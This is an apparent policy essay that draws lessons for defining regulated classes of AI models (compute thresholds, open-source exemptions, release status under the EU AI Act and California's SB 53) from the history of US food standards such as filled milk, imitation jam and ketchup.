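Filled milk is skimmed milk with a cheaper fat, such as coconut oil, in place of the butterfat. Congress treated it more harshly than margarine. The Filled Milk Act of 1923 banned it from interstate commerce, with penalties of up to a $1,000 fine, a year in prison or both. A product met the definition only if it was made from milk, cream or skimmed milk, contained added fat or oil other than milk fat, and was "in imitation or semblance of" milk, cream or skimmed milk.

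The Carolene Products Company sold a canned filled milk called Milnut. When prosecutors charged it with shipping Milnut across state lines, the company challenged the statute, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *United States v. Carolene Products Co.* (1938). Congress had heard evidence that filled milk lacked nutrients and was easy to pass off as ordinary milk, and the Court required only some rational basis for the ban. The company objected that Congress had left margarine legal, but the Court answered that a legislature may act against one abuse without acting against every similar one.

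By the time of a second prosecution, the company had dealt with the health problem by adding fish liver oil to restore vitamins A and D, and its labels listed the ingredients truthfully. It conceded that the product fitted the words of the definition but argued that it was outside their spirit. In 1944 the Supreme Court rejected the argument and upheld the convictions. The Court reasoned that Congress had also wanted to prevent confusion, and that ordinary buyers still could not tell the contents of the can from evaporated milk. The company did not need to have intended an imitation, as long as the ingredients produced one.

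A developer could be in the same position under a compute threshold. If it trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and then makes it demonstrably safe, California still counts the model as a frontier model. That may be right for a disclosure law, since the state wants to see the evidence of safety. With a heavier duty, developers have one less reason to make a model safe if the duty applies either way, so a drafter might prefer to exempt those that prove they have done so.

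In 1949, after the second case, the company opened a factory that straddled the border between Missouri and Oklahoma, with a brass strip across the floor to mark the line. Blackman (2012), in *Constitutional Places*, describes separate canning lines, loading bays and trucks for each state, and workers added the vegetable oil on the appropriate side. The product was still filled milk, but none of it entered interstate commerce. AI laws that apply wherever users can reach a model leave much less room for this manoeuvre.

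Other manufacturers sold a similar drink that the definition did not cover. *Nutritional, Technical, and Economic Aspects of Milk Substitutes*, a University of Minnesota bulletin from the late 1960s by Hammond, Coulter and Sirny, describes "imitation milk" made from vegetable fat, corn syrup solids, emulsifiers and sodium caseinate, a milk protein. The drink grew out of the technology for non-dairy coffee creamers and looked and tasted much like milk. It fell outside the federal act and most of the state laws because it was not made by adding fat to milk. Hammond, Coulter and Sirny found it inconsistent for a state to ban filled milk while allowing the non-dairy substitute.

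The company, by now called Milnot after its product, used that inconsistency to win. In *Milnot Company v. Richardson* (1972), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Illinois found that Milnot still met the statutory definition. But the court compared Milnot with the legal imitations, some of which contained sodium caseinate made by treating skim milk with acid, and could find no rational ground for banning one and allowing the others, so it held the ban unconstitutional as applied to Milnot. Strong recounts in *A Post-Script to Carolene Products* that the government filed an appeal and then withdrew it, and that in 1973 the FDA announced it would stop enforcing the act.

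The 1972 ruling came from a single trial judge, and no higher court reviewed it, so it is weak authority for attacking a compute threshold. It rested, though, on a principle the Supreme Court had accepted in 1938, that a company may challenge a law by showing that the facts that justified it no longer exist. If models trained with 10^25 operations became as dangerous as those trained with 10^26, and a statute still burdened only the larger ones, its defenders could cite the Court's tolerance for partial solutions. But the longer the statute left out the smaller models, the more their case would resemble the government's in *Milnot*.

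### "Open source" as a protected name

Developers do compete for one label in AI law, "open source," which originally described software that anyone may use, study, change and pass on. The label attracts users and goodwill, and in the EU it also brings lighter duties. As with jam, the drafter has to deal with producers who have reason to claim the name for something that only partly qualifies.

Under EU law, the provider of an open-source general-purpose model does not have to keep technical documentation for regulators or prepare documentation for companies that build on the model. A provider based outside the EU also does not have to appoint a representative there. Providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because releasing a model reveals little about either. Models with systemic risk do not qualify for the exemption. The 70-billion-parameter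 model from the earlier examples could qualify, but it would normally lose the exemption if its training compute passed 10^25 FLOP.

The Commission interprets the conditions strictly in its guidelines. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and if any of those rights is missing, the provider is not exempt. A licence fails if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires companies with more than a certain number of users to get extra permission. A qualifying licence may require credit to the original developer, or require modified versions to carry comparable terms. It may also restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and non-discriminatory.

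The provider must also publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use, and may not charge for the model. The Commission counts some indirect charges too, such as requiring users to buy support or hosting the model only on a website with paid advertisements. Collecting users' personal data counts as payment unless it serves only the model's security. A provider may still sell optional services, and may release a basic model under an open licence while selling a premium version with advanced features.

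The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published a separate definition of open-source AI in October 2024. To meet it, a developer must release the parameters, the code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must also let users use the system for any purpose. Some free-software advocates thought the definition too weak because a developer can comply without releasing the training data itself.

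The Initiative's definition is stricter than the Commission's conditions in at least two respects. A developer could meet the Commission's conditions but fail the Initiative's definition if it publishes a model's parameters but not its training code, or if its licence forbids using the model to design weapons. Because the Initiative's definition has no legal force, a developer that fails it loses only some credibility, whereas failing the Commission's conditions makes a developer subject to the full set of duties.

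The best-known dispute concerns Meta's Llama models. Meta called them open source, but the licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users at the time of a model's release to request separate permission, and a use policy banned a list of activities. The Initiative said Llama was not open source. Meta replied that no single definition of open-source AI existed. Under the Commission's guidelines, the user limit alone would disqualify the licence. Critics could make this case without Meta's help because licences are public, which makes the open-source exemption much easier for outsiders to police than a compute threshold.

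### Asking who gains

Before writing a definition, a drafter should ask who benefits from being in the class. The drafter should ask this separately for every class and exemption in the law, because the answer can differ between clauses. Under the EU AI Act, the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model would prefer that it not count as a general-purpose model. If it does count, the developer would like it to qualify as open source and would certainly want to keep it out of the systemic-risk class. The Commission can reasonably presume that the model is general-purpose and require the developer to prove otherwise. For the open-source exemption, the Commission should make no presumption and should ask to see the licence.

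## Stopping firms from leaving the class by changing the name

Relabelling means changing a product's name or declared status without changing the product. It is usually a cheaper way out of a regulated class than changing the recipe. Since 1906, American lawmakers, judges and regulators have tried to stop makers of inferior food from avoiding the rules by relabelling. Most of their fixes blocked one way of doing this but still allowed another.

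### Distinctive names, 1906 to 1938

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 treated a food as adulterated if its maker substituted any substance "wholly or in part" for the real article. Forte points out that a literal reading would have blocked most improvements to manufactured food, because most of them replace one ingredient with another. Congress therefore exempted two groups of foods, provided they contained no harmful additions: compounds, imitations and blends plainly labelled as such, and mixtures sold under "their own distinctive names". Under the conditions quoted in a 1914 decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, a food sold under a distinctive name could not be an imitation of another article or use that article's name, and the label had to state where the food was made.

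Judges applied the exemptions inconsistently. Forte reports that they accepted "Grape Smack" as a distinctive name for an imitation grape juice, and "C.A.P." for a mixture of calcium acid phosphate and corn starch. One court accepted "Macaroons", while others rejected "Mapleine" and "Maple Flavo" for imitation maple flavourings. Word order could decide a case. A court condemned "Compound White Pepper", which contained added corn, but indicated that it would have allowed "White Pepper Compound", because it thought shoppers would take the first name to mean extra-strong pepper and the second to mean pepper plus something else.

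Jam makers had a strong reason to use the exemption after the First World War. According to the FDA, the industry had expanded to supply troops, and afterwards it had too many factories and competed on price. By 1919 an inventor had patented a process for refining pectin, which let makers set a jelly with little or no fruit. In 1924 federal officials offered, as a compromise, not to prosecute products with 25 to 45 pounds of fruit for every 55 pounds of sugar if the label called the product a compound. They drew up a sample label so plain that nobody was likely to mistake the product for jam. The makers turned down the offer and invented distinctive names instead.

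The maker of Bred-Spred, the boldest of these products, coloured and flavoured it to resemble preserves, packed it in expensive glass jars and advertised it aggressively. According to a recipe in the 10th Circuit's jam opinion, the strawberry version had 17 parts strawberries to 55 parts sugar, which is less than two-fifths of the fruit in the government's guideline for the same amount of sugar.

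The government lost three cases, in 1927, 1929 and 1931. In the first, as Forte reads an ambiguous opinion, the judge concluded that a food was exempt if its label did not carry another food's distinctive name. An appeals court threw out the second because the first had already settled the same issues. In the third, the government argued that Bred-Spred concealed its own inferiority. The judges answered that none of the ingredients was of low quality and that nobody had proved that sellers passed the product off as jam. The government also argued that Bred-Spred was an imitation of jam that wasn't labelled as one, but it had left its sample jars out of the appeal record, so the judges had nothing to compare.

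Forte thinks the government might have won the third case with better preparation, since the exemption did not cover imitations. Some courts had read it that way. The law might therefore have been workable, but nobody could predict how a given judge would apply it. After the Department of Justice declined to take the case to the Supreme Court, the Bureau of Chemistry recommended that Congress repeal the exemption.

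In 1938, Congress stopped firms from avoiding a food standard just by changing a product's name. The new act required a label to bear the food's common or usual name, according to the FDA's *The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*. If a food had a standard of identity, section 403(g) covered any product that "purports to be" that food, whatever the label called it. In 1935, a Senate committee had promised that an earlier version of the bill would close the "loophole" of distinctive names. It also promised that the bill would leave ordinary brand names alone and exempt foods that were "distinctive in content as well as in name" and that one company had the exclusive right to make.

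Under a separate rule in the act, section 403(c), an imitation of another food was misbranded unless its label bore the word "imitation", followed by the name of that food, in type of uniform size and prominence. Congress had not explained how this rule fitted with section 403(g). If a product looked like jam but had too little fruit and was labelled "imitation jam", section 403(c) seemed to allow it and section 403(g) seemed to forbid it.

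### Ketchup with preservative

The first major test of "purports to be" involved a better product than Bred-Spred. Libby, McNeill & Libby sold a grade of ketchup in large cans, mainly to hotels and restaurants, that cost about 25 percent less than table ketchup because it contained less sugar. Sugar and vinegar help preserve ketchup, so the company added 0.1 percent sodium benzoate to keep opened cans from spoiling. The preservative was harmless, did not affect the taste and was common in jellies and margarine, but the ketchup standard did not permit it. A trade association that included Libby had asked for an amendment without success.

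Federal officials seized 306 cases of Libby's catsup in Brooklyn in November 1941, although Libby had labelled the cans "tomato catsup with preservative", stated the amount of preservative, and declared that the contents did not conform to the government standard. The National Library of Medicine's *Misbranding of tomato catsup* (1945) records the seizure.

In *Libby, McNeill & Libby v. United States* (1945), the Second Circuit upheld the condemnation. Libby argued that the label determined what a food purported to be, and that this label was true. The judges instead considered how the market treated the product, which looked, tasted and smelled like ketchup. Dealers ordered and invoiced it as ketchup, and cheap restaurants put it on their tables as ketchup. The judges reasoned that if a company could escape a standard by adding "mere words of qualification or description" to the common name,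 it could leave out any ingredient it liked as long as it said so on the label. Libby also warned that such a ruling would "lay a dead hand on progress" by discouraging new foods. The court told Libby to take that complaint to the regulator or to Congress.

The Second Circuit distinguished Libby's label from an arbitrary or fanciful name such as "Smack", which might prompt a buyer to ask what the food was. A manufacturer could have taken this as a hint that bringing back distinctive names might be a way to avoid the standard.

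In 1950 a company tried something close to that with "Leader Brand Strawberry Fruit Spread". In *United States v. 30 Cases, Etc*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Iowa found that the jars and labels resembled those of ordinary jam, that grocers shelved the product among the jams, and that at least one shop had advertised it as jam. One of the company's own witnesses testified that he could easily tell the spread from strawberry jam, then failed to do so under cross-examination. The judge condemned the product even though its label listed the ingredients truthfully. In his view, Congress had designed the law for a public that includes "the ignorant, the unthinking, and the credulous", rather than for critical shoppers. He found that the average consumer took "fruit spread" to mean jam or something like it.

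After these two decisions, relabelling seemed almost useless. A product belonged to the class if ordinary buyers and sellers treated it as a member, even if it had a new name or an honest qualification.

### Imitation jam

The Supreme Court reopened the question a year later in *62 Cases of Jam*. A Colorado company sold a product made of 55 percent sugar, 25 percent fruit and 20 percent pectin solution as "Delicious Brand Imitation Jam". Hotels served it as jam without telling guests it was imitation, and grocers delivered it to customers who had ordered jam by telephone. The parties agreed on these facts, and also agreed that the product was wholesome.

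The trial court ruled for the company, and the 10th Circuit reversed by two votes to one. The majority closely followed the reasoning of the ketchup decision. It added that Congress let a food below a quality standard stay on sale if the label disclosed the shortfall, but made no such allowance for a food that failed to meet its standard of identity. The majority denied that it was driving a cheap food off the market, because the company could still sell the product as, for example, "syrup and fruit thickened with pectin".

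Judge Pickett dissented, arguing that the government's position left section 403(c) without effect, because every good imitation looks and tastes like the original. He noted that the regulator had suggested this label and had accepted "imitation" on substandard foods until at least 1941. The product cost roughly half as much as standard jam, and he could not believe that Congress meant to make poor families buy the expensive kind.

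The Supreme Court agreed with him by seven votes to two. Justice Frankfurter, writing for the majority, read "imitation" in its ordinary sense and found that this product was plainly an imitation of jam. Section 403(c) expressly let a company sell an imitation under that label, and he would not read section 403(g) as silently removing that permission. The jam purported to be "only what it is", an imitation. He added that Congress could ban wholesome, accurately labelled substitutes, but it had not said so.

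In a four-sentence dissent joined by Justice Black, Justice Douglas called the majority's reasoning "tortuous" and argued that if the product had not purported to be jam, the company would have had no claim to press and the government nothing to object to. His point seems to be that nobody would have bought the product unless it could stand in for jam.

The results of the two decisions are consistent, but only narrowly. The jam maker printed the word that section 403(c) prescribed, "imitation", and Libby did not. Forte draws roughly the same rule from the cases, that once a food has a standard, a product must conform to it or, perhaps, carry that word.

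The reasoning is much harder to reconcile. Judge Pickett tried to distinguish the ketchup case by saying that Libby had sold its product as the standard article. But Libby stated outright on its label that the ketchup did not meet the government standard, which is a fuller disclosure than "imitation". Diners in both cases did not see the label, because neither the can nor the jar came to the table. The Second Circuit treated diners' confusion as evidence of what the food purported to be, while the Supreme Court treated the label as decisive.

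Together, the cases also favoured the worse product. They allowed the sale of jam with little more than half the required fruit but barred ketchup that met its standard except for one harmless preservative. Libby might have tried the name "imitation ketchup" after 1951, but "imitation" hardly fits in ordinary English, because ketchup with a preservative in it is still ketchup.

The ruling let any jam maker avoid the standard by labeling its product with the unflattering word "imitation." According to the FDA, the term was not commercially popular and companies rarely used it, so the standard kept most of its force in practice even though the government had lost the case.

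### The 1973 rule on imitations

The word "imitation" caused a different problem for makers of new foods. In 1952 the government seized about 650 cases of Chil-Zert, a frozen chocolate dessert made with soy fat and protein instead of milk fat and protein, because the label did not call it an imitation. The company pointed out that the label was truthful. In *United States v. 651 Cases, More or Less, of Chocolate Chil-Zert* (1953), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of New York replied that the company was arguing as if the distinctive-name exemption were still in force. He considered the dessert's taste, colour, texture, packaging, uses and method of manufacture together, and concluded that it was imitation ice cream.

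Under this approach, a substitute at least as nourishing as the original could still have to carry a word suggesting it was less so. Critics, including a 1969 White House conference on nutrition, thought this deterred useful new products. In response, the FDA proposed a regulation in January 1973 and issued it that August after considering 236 comments.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Federation of Homemakers v. Schmidt* (1974) reproduces the regulation's text. A food is an imitation if it substitutes for another food, resembles it, and is "nutritionally inferior" to it. Inferiority includes any reduction in an essential nutrient that the original supplies in a measurable amount, meaning at least 2 percent of the recommended daily allowance per serving. Reductions in fat or calories do not count if the label meets certain other rules. A substitute that is not inferior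 does not have to be labeled "imitation", but it must have a common or usual name or, if it has none, a description, and the name or description must not be misleading.

Suppose that a serving of cheese supplies 20 percent of the daily allowance of calcium. A substitute that supplies 19 percent is an imitation. A substitute that matches the cheese in calcium and every other measurable nutrient is not, even if it is made from much cheaper ingredients and tastes worse. The test also has little effect on foods that contain few nutrients. If a serving of jam supplies less than 2 percent of the allowance for every listed nutrient, a company could remove half the fruit and the product would not be an imitation under this rule. The company could not call the product jam, though, because the jam standard would still apply.

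The Federation of Homemakers, a national consumer group, sued. It argued that the Supreme Court had left the meaning of "imitation" to ordinary English, in which a copy is an imitation no matter how nutritious it is, and that the Chil-Zert decision required the FDA to consider every kind of resemblance. The Federation said the agency should write new standards of identity for enriched or artificially sweetened foods if it did not want them labeled "imitation."

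The FDA replied that the word implied inferiority and would deter shoppers from buying good substitutes. It also defended using nutrition as the measure of inferiority. Taste, smell and appearance could help show that one food was a substitute for another, but the agency thought them too subjective to prove that it was worse.

The trial judge upheld the FDA's rule. He accepted that more standards of identity might be better policy, but thought the choice belonged to the agency. The D.C. Circuit affirmed his ruling in *Federation of Homemakers, Appellant, v. Alexander Schmidt* (1976). Congress had left "imitation" undefined, so the court asked only whether the agency's definition was reasonable and compatible with the statute. The court also relied on a clause it called a "safety valve", which lets the FDA propose a separate rule for a food that is inferior in some other way.

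The new definition was far easier to apply than the Chil-Zert test because a laboratory can measure calcium but not resemblance. But the consumer group had a point about money. Standards of identity existed partly to stop producers from skimping on the expensive ingredient, and a nutrition test reveals that only if the expensive ingredient is also the nourishing one.

### Cheese product and chocolate flavour

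Producers today rarely need the word "imitation", because they can drop the protected name and use a plain description that no standard covers.

Kraft avoided a federal standard by renaming its processed cheese slices. The standard for "pasteurized process cheese food" requires cheese to make up at least 51 percent of the product's weight and lists the other dairy ingredients a company may add. Milk protein concentrate, a cheap dried ingredient, is not on the list. In December 2002 the FDA warned Kraft about using the concentrate in products sold under standardised names. Kraft kept the ingredient and relabelled the slices "pasteurized prepared cheese product", a name that no standard covered. Buyers could still read the ingredients list, but they lost the guarantee that more than half of the slice was cheese, and the new name was unlikely to alert them.

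In the early 2010s Breyers relabelled many of its ice creams as "frozen dairy dessert". American ice cream must contain at least 10 percent milk fat and weigh at least 4.5 pounds a gallon, which limits how much air a company can whip into it. A frozen dairy dessert has neither minimum. Ice cream is sold by volume, and the nutrition panel shows a shopper the fat but not how much of that volume is air.

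Buyers learned more from the British case of 2025. Cocoa prices had passed $12,000 a tonne in December 2024, and McVitie's changed the coating on its Penguin and Club biscuits to contain more palm and shea oil than cocoa. Milk chocolate in the United Kingdom must contain at least 20 percent cocoa solids and 20 percent milk solids. The company therefore had to describe the biscuits as "chocolate flavour", and it dropped an old Club slogan about having a lot of chocolate on your biscuit. It said consumers in its taste tests liked the new coatings as much as the old ones. National newspapers and broadcasters covered the change, so many people learned about a reformulation they might never have noticed from the taste.

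A judge who followed the Leader Brand decision might have condemned the American products, because shops sell frozen dairy dessert in the same freezers and tubs as ice cream, to people who mostly want ice cream. In practice, though, a company can usually keep selling its product if it gives up the exact protected name and describes the product truthfully. That is tolerable for a rule that protects a name, since the company has stopped using the name, but it would be a poor outcome for a rule that triggers a duty, because a company could escape the duty by changing the name.

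### Changing a model's status

Renaming a model does not change whether it meets a compute threshold. If a developer uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model, California counts the same total whether the developer markets it as a model, an assistant or a research companion. The food cases depended on what shoppers understood, which does not affect a compute count.

AI laws attach duties to a model's status as well as its size, and the developer usually describes that status. The developer can call a model a prototype, an internal tool, a minor update or a component of a larger system. Unlike a jam maker, it does not lose sales by choosing a less impressive description.

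Developers have already used such descriptions to explain missing safety reports, though under voluntary commitments and not under these statutes. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which it reports safety tests, it said the release was "experimental". It published a card some weeks later, and that August 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking an international pledge. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without its usual safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Neither dispute shows how a court would treat the same argument, and the result under the statutes depends on the description.

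The EU's exclusion for research, development and prototyping ends when a model is "placed on the market". The AI Act defines this as the first supply of a model for distribution or use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free "research preview", but that label would not have mattered under the Act's definition, because the company was supplying the model to the public.

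The Act also excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The exclusion has no end date, but a company that also sold access to its model would lose it.

California's definition of a frontier model has no research exclusion, but its definition of "deploy" leaves a possible loophole. Under SB 53, a company must publish a transparency report when it deploys a frontier model. Deploying means making the model available to a third party, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate it. This exception sensibly lets a company give an unfinished model to outside safety testers. In theory, a company could also enrol 50,000 customers in an "evaluation programme" and argue that it had not deployed the model. A regulator would have a good reply, since customers who use a model for their daily work are not mainly evaluating it.

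A developer may keep its best model for internal use, such as writing code or running experiments. The EU AI Act is weakest on this case. Its concept of "putting into service", which includes a company's own use, applies to AI systems and not to models. A recital states that the duties on models should not apply to a company's own model if it uses the model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The next sentence adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The two statements are in tension, and recitals do not bind in the way that articles do.

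A sharper definition of "model", such as the one Sun and colleagues propose, would not settle this, because the difficulty is how the company uses the model. A company could argue that a model which only helps its engineers is not essential to anything it sells. The Commission could answer that the company's products now depend on that help. Drafters of similar laws should expect the company's argument, though it is still hypothetical.

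California handles internal use better. Its definition depends on training, not release, so a developer that keeps a model in-house stays in the class. Large frontier developers must also cover the risks of internal use in their published frameworks and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments. A developer that does not release the model avoids the transparency report.

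SB 53 requires a transparency report for a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one, but it does not define "substantially". A developer could therefore reach a much more capable model through a series of updates, each too small to count as substantial, without publishing a second report. This is another hypothetical route. A version number doesn't show whether a model has changed substantially, so a regulator would have to compare the current model with the one described in the last report, not with the previous update.

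The Commission's guidelines take a broader view. They treat everything that a provider builds from one large initial training run as the same model throughout its life. A provider cannot escape by calling the tenth update a mere version, because the duties already cover the whole series and the compute adds up. (Models that other companies modify raise separate difficulties.)

**"A system and not a model"** is the only one of the four descriptions with documented legal disputes behind it, mostly under privacy law. Sun and colleagues describe Clearview AI, an American company that trained a facial recognition system on up to three billion images. Regulators argued that the system violated privacy rights. Clearview answered that its algorithm was a neutral model, separate from its database of faces. The company has continued to operate in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada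 or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute that split mainly to differences between privacy laws, so Clearview's continued operation in the United States is weak evidence that its argument works.

The boundary between model and system limited what Italy's data protection authority achieved in 2023. It banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, the model inside it, and let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures. The disclosures changed the system, but the data may have remained in the model.

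The EU Act mostly prevents a developer that builds a product on its own model from leaving the class by calling the product a system. Under the same recital on internal use, a provider that puts its own model into its own system and markets the system has also placed the model on the market. California's statute does not separate models from systems, which happens to help the regulator, because a developer can hardly escape the statute by calling its product a system.

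### Defining status by conduct

The distinctive-name exemption failed because a company could satisfy it by choosing words. "Purports to be" worked better, at least until 1951, because it made judges look at how people sold and used the product. A drafter can treat release in the same way:

> A developer releases a model when it allows any person outside the developer and its affiliates to use the model, whether or not it charges for that use and however it describes the release.

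This wording covers previews, experiments and products with the model inside them. It does not cover purely internal use, so duties that concern internal risks should begin with training, as California's do. It also covers access for outside safety testers. Requiring companies to publish a full report before giving testers access would discourage testing, so the drafter will probably want to exempt that access.

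The exemption should have verifiable limits, such as caps on the number of testers and the number of months. If it requires only that the purpose be "evaluation", a developer can use that word much as the Colorado company used "imitation", and with less to lose, because "evaluation" is not a disparaging label.

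## Choosing the property that defines the class

The drafter still has to decide which property puts a product in the class, even if no one can escape the definition by renaming the product. American food standards have relied on ingredients, their functions, production methods, and nutrition. AI laws rely mostly on training compute, which a developer can estimate in advance, but it is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do.

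### Closed recipes and Quaker's farina

A closed recipe lists the only ingredients a food may contain. Congress expected standards of identity to be closed recipes. The FDA supported this approach because it simplified enforcement, and large food companies had few objections, partly because the standards often endorsed particular products and ingredients.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Security Administrator v. Quaker Oats Co* (1943) shows how a closed recipe could exclude an honestly labeled product. Quaker had sold farina with added vitamin D for ten years, in packages that named the vitamin and gave the dose. The Federal Security Administrator then set standards for 16 milled wheat products. Quaker's cereal no longer qualified as plain farina, and it didn't qualify as enriched farina because it lacked the required vitamin B1, riboflavin, nicotinic acid and iron.

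The Seventh Circuit set the rules aside because it saw no evidence that Quaker's product had misled anyone. It thought the name "enriched farina" was more likely to confuse shoppers, because the label did not have to list the required nutrients.

The Supreme Court reversed. Chief Justice Stone cited testimony that millers were selling many different enriched mixtures, and that shoppers wanted such foods but could not judge which was better. A truthful label did not solve that problem, because a parent could read "vitamin D" on the box without knowing that the cereal lacked the B vitamins and iron that milling had removed. Stone also reasoned that a definition would be useless if producers could add any ingredient they liked, "however wholesome".

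The Court decided only that a rational administrator could have chosen this rule, not that it was the best one. Still, meeting the enriched standard would probably have cost Quaker little, since the company conceded that adding the four missing nutrients might cost a fraction of a cent per pound. The FDA also says that the standards for enriched foods, together with state laws, helped eliminate deficiency diseases such as pellagra.

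A closed recipe cost Quaker the use of a name for its unusual product, but in a law that imposes duties, it would let a developer with an unusual model escape them. If a statute covered only models with a particular architecture, the first company to find a better one would be exempt, even though regulators would probably want to know about that model most of all. The EU AI Act avoids this problem by mentioning self-supervised training as typical of general-purpose models without requiring it.

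### Methods, functions and nutrition

A standard can also specify how a producer makes a food. The US Department of Agriculture requires barbecued meat to be cooked with dry heat from burning hardwood or coals. Stanley, writing for George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, points out that an ingredients list might not tell shoppers whether meat was cooked this way. But an inspector may have to visit the smokehouse or trust its records. Defining a class of AI models by training compute is closer to this kind of standard than to a fruit ratio, since compute measures work done during production.

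The recipe approach worked badly for the new processed foods of the 1950s. As the FDA's *Food Standard Innovations* recounts, the agency first departed from it in 1961, with a standard for frozen raw breaded shrimp. Instead of listing every optional ingredient, the standard allowed any "safe and suitable" batter and breading ingredients. The FDA later defined the phrase in its regulations and applied it to whole functional categories, such as preservatives and emulsifiers. A company could then switch to a new preservative without getting the standard amended first. If the 1941 ketchup standard had contained such a clause, Libby could probably have used its sodium benzoate.

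Functional categories give companies more discretion, and consumer groups do not always trust companies to use it well. The Center for Science in the Public Interest opposed an industry proposal to let companies vary standardised foods without specific FDA approval. It warned that bakers could add deceptive colourings to bread and manufacturers could put palm oil in chocolate. It preferred narrow amendments to the standards, with faster review for uncontroversial ones.

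The 1973 rule on imitations used a fourth property, nutritional equivalence, which let manufacturers change the ingredients as long as they kept the nutrients. A capability threshold works similarly, because it classifies a model by what it can do, regardless of how the developer trained it.

### The case for disclosure

In a 1974 article in the *Columbia Law Review*, which the FDA quotes, Richard Merrill and Earl Collier concluded that "regulation should shift away from controlling food composition" and towards giving consumers fuller information. Under the old system, makers of standardised foods had to list only certain optional ingredients, while makers of other foods had to list everything. This supported their case, because shoppers knew less about the foods that the government had defined most carefully.

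American policy has moved much closer to their position. The FDA extended ingredient labelling in the 1970s, and fruit spreads with more fruit and less sugar than jam came onto the market. In 2025 the FDA justified its plan to drop 52 standards partly by citing advances in food science and additional consumer protections. The nutrition scholar Marion Nestle expected dropping them to make little difference, because companies would still have to disclose what was in the food.

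The best reply comes from the historian Xaq Frohlich (2022), who argues in *Making Food Standard* that informative labelling "led to precisely the problem government standards were intended to solve". Consumer advocates in the 1930s had wanted those standards to simplify choices at the grocery store. A label leaves shoppers to compare products themselves, though they may lack the time or knowledge to do so. It can also omit the important fact. Labels list ingredients in order of weight, so a list that begins "sugar, strawberries" does not show whether the jar is 45 percent fruit or 25 percent.

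Disclosure is more promising for AI than for food, because regulators and outside researchers can interpret a technical report better than most shoppers can interpret a label. But a disclosure law still needs a class definition. California's SB 53, which is mainly a disclosure law, has to specify which developers must disclose.

### Candidate properties for AI models

A drafter needs to know when each property becomes known as well as how closely it tracks danger.

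| Property | When it can be known | How closely it tracks danger | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Estimated before training; final when training ends | Loosely, through capability | Efficient training methods; compute spent while answering |
| Parameters and amount of data | Planned before training | More loosely than compute | Small models trained on very good data |
| Capability | After training | Closely, if tests cover the dangerous skills | Skills that nobody tests |
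| Risk | After training, and sometimes only after release | Directly, in principle | Harms that evaluators did not foresee |
| Number of users | After release | Closely for harms that grow with use | Internal models; rare misuse with catastrophic results |
| Developer's size | Before training | Loosely | Small or unprofitable developers with powerful models |

The main advantage of compute is that developers know it early. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates of the total are very uncertain when the company plans its infrastructure, 3 to 12 months before training. They become reliable in the last two weeks or so, once the company has settled the design and committed the chips. A law that requires security measures during training can therefore use compute as its trigger, but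 not a test score, because there is no finished model to test.

**Parameters and data** are also known early, but *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* reports that compute is often considered the best of the three measures because it follows performance most closely and is hard to manipulate. A parameter threshold can also go out of date quickly. Erben and colleagues describe a mathematics benchmark on which models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80 percent. Researchers raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45 to 68 percent through specialised training that took about 2 percent of the original compute. Such small models still seem less flexible than larger ones across subjects. But a model of that size would have fallen well short of the "tens of billions of parameters" in the first definition of Executive Order 14110, even if it were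 dangerous in its speciality.

**Capability** is closer to what legislators care about, and a capability threshold does not become obsolete just because training gets cheaper. But good tests are hard to design, and their results come late. **Risk** is closer still, and a definition based on it could exempt a highly capable model that its developer had shown to be safe. However, *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* says risk is even harder to measure than capability.

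**The number of users** matters most for harms that spread with use, such as bad medical advice. The EU AI Act counts it among the criteria for designating a model, and presumes a high impact on the internal market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the Union. But a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even with only one malicious user, and a model that a company keeps for its own engineers may have no outside users.

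*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* also considers novelty as a property. The US Toxic Substances Control Act requires a licence for any chemical that isn't on the government's list of known substances. An AI law could similarly cover models whose abilities regulators don't yet understand, and stop covering them as they become familiar. This would fit the word "frontier", but regulators would still need a practical way to tell which models were unfamiliar, and might end up using compute.

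### How far compute still predicts capability

The largest recent study supports using compute to find the most capable models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examined 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It compared each model's training compute with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and separated the effect of compute from the effects of industry-wide progress, each company's own methods, and the peculiarities of individual models. Compute accounted for 77 percent of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best early model, and 88 percent for GPT-4.5, the best late model.

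Across all 809 models, however, compute explained only 32 percent of the variation in scores. On average, ten times as much compute would raise a model's score from 50 percent to about 69 percent, after correction for guessing. Among the larger models from major developers, the same increase would raise it only to about 61 percent.

Models from the same company also differed widely. After adjusting for release date, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as models at the 10th. If that gap held at larger scales, a model trained with 2.5 × 10^24 operations could perform as well as one trained with just over 10^26, but only the less efficient model would count as a frontier model under California law. Some compute figures for proprietary models are outside estimates, but compute remained the main driver of performance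 at the frontier when the researchers excluded those models.

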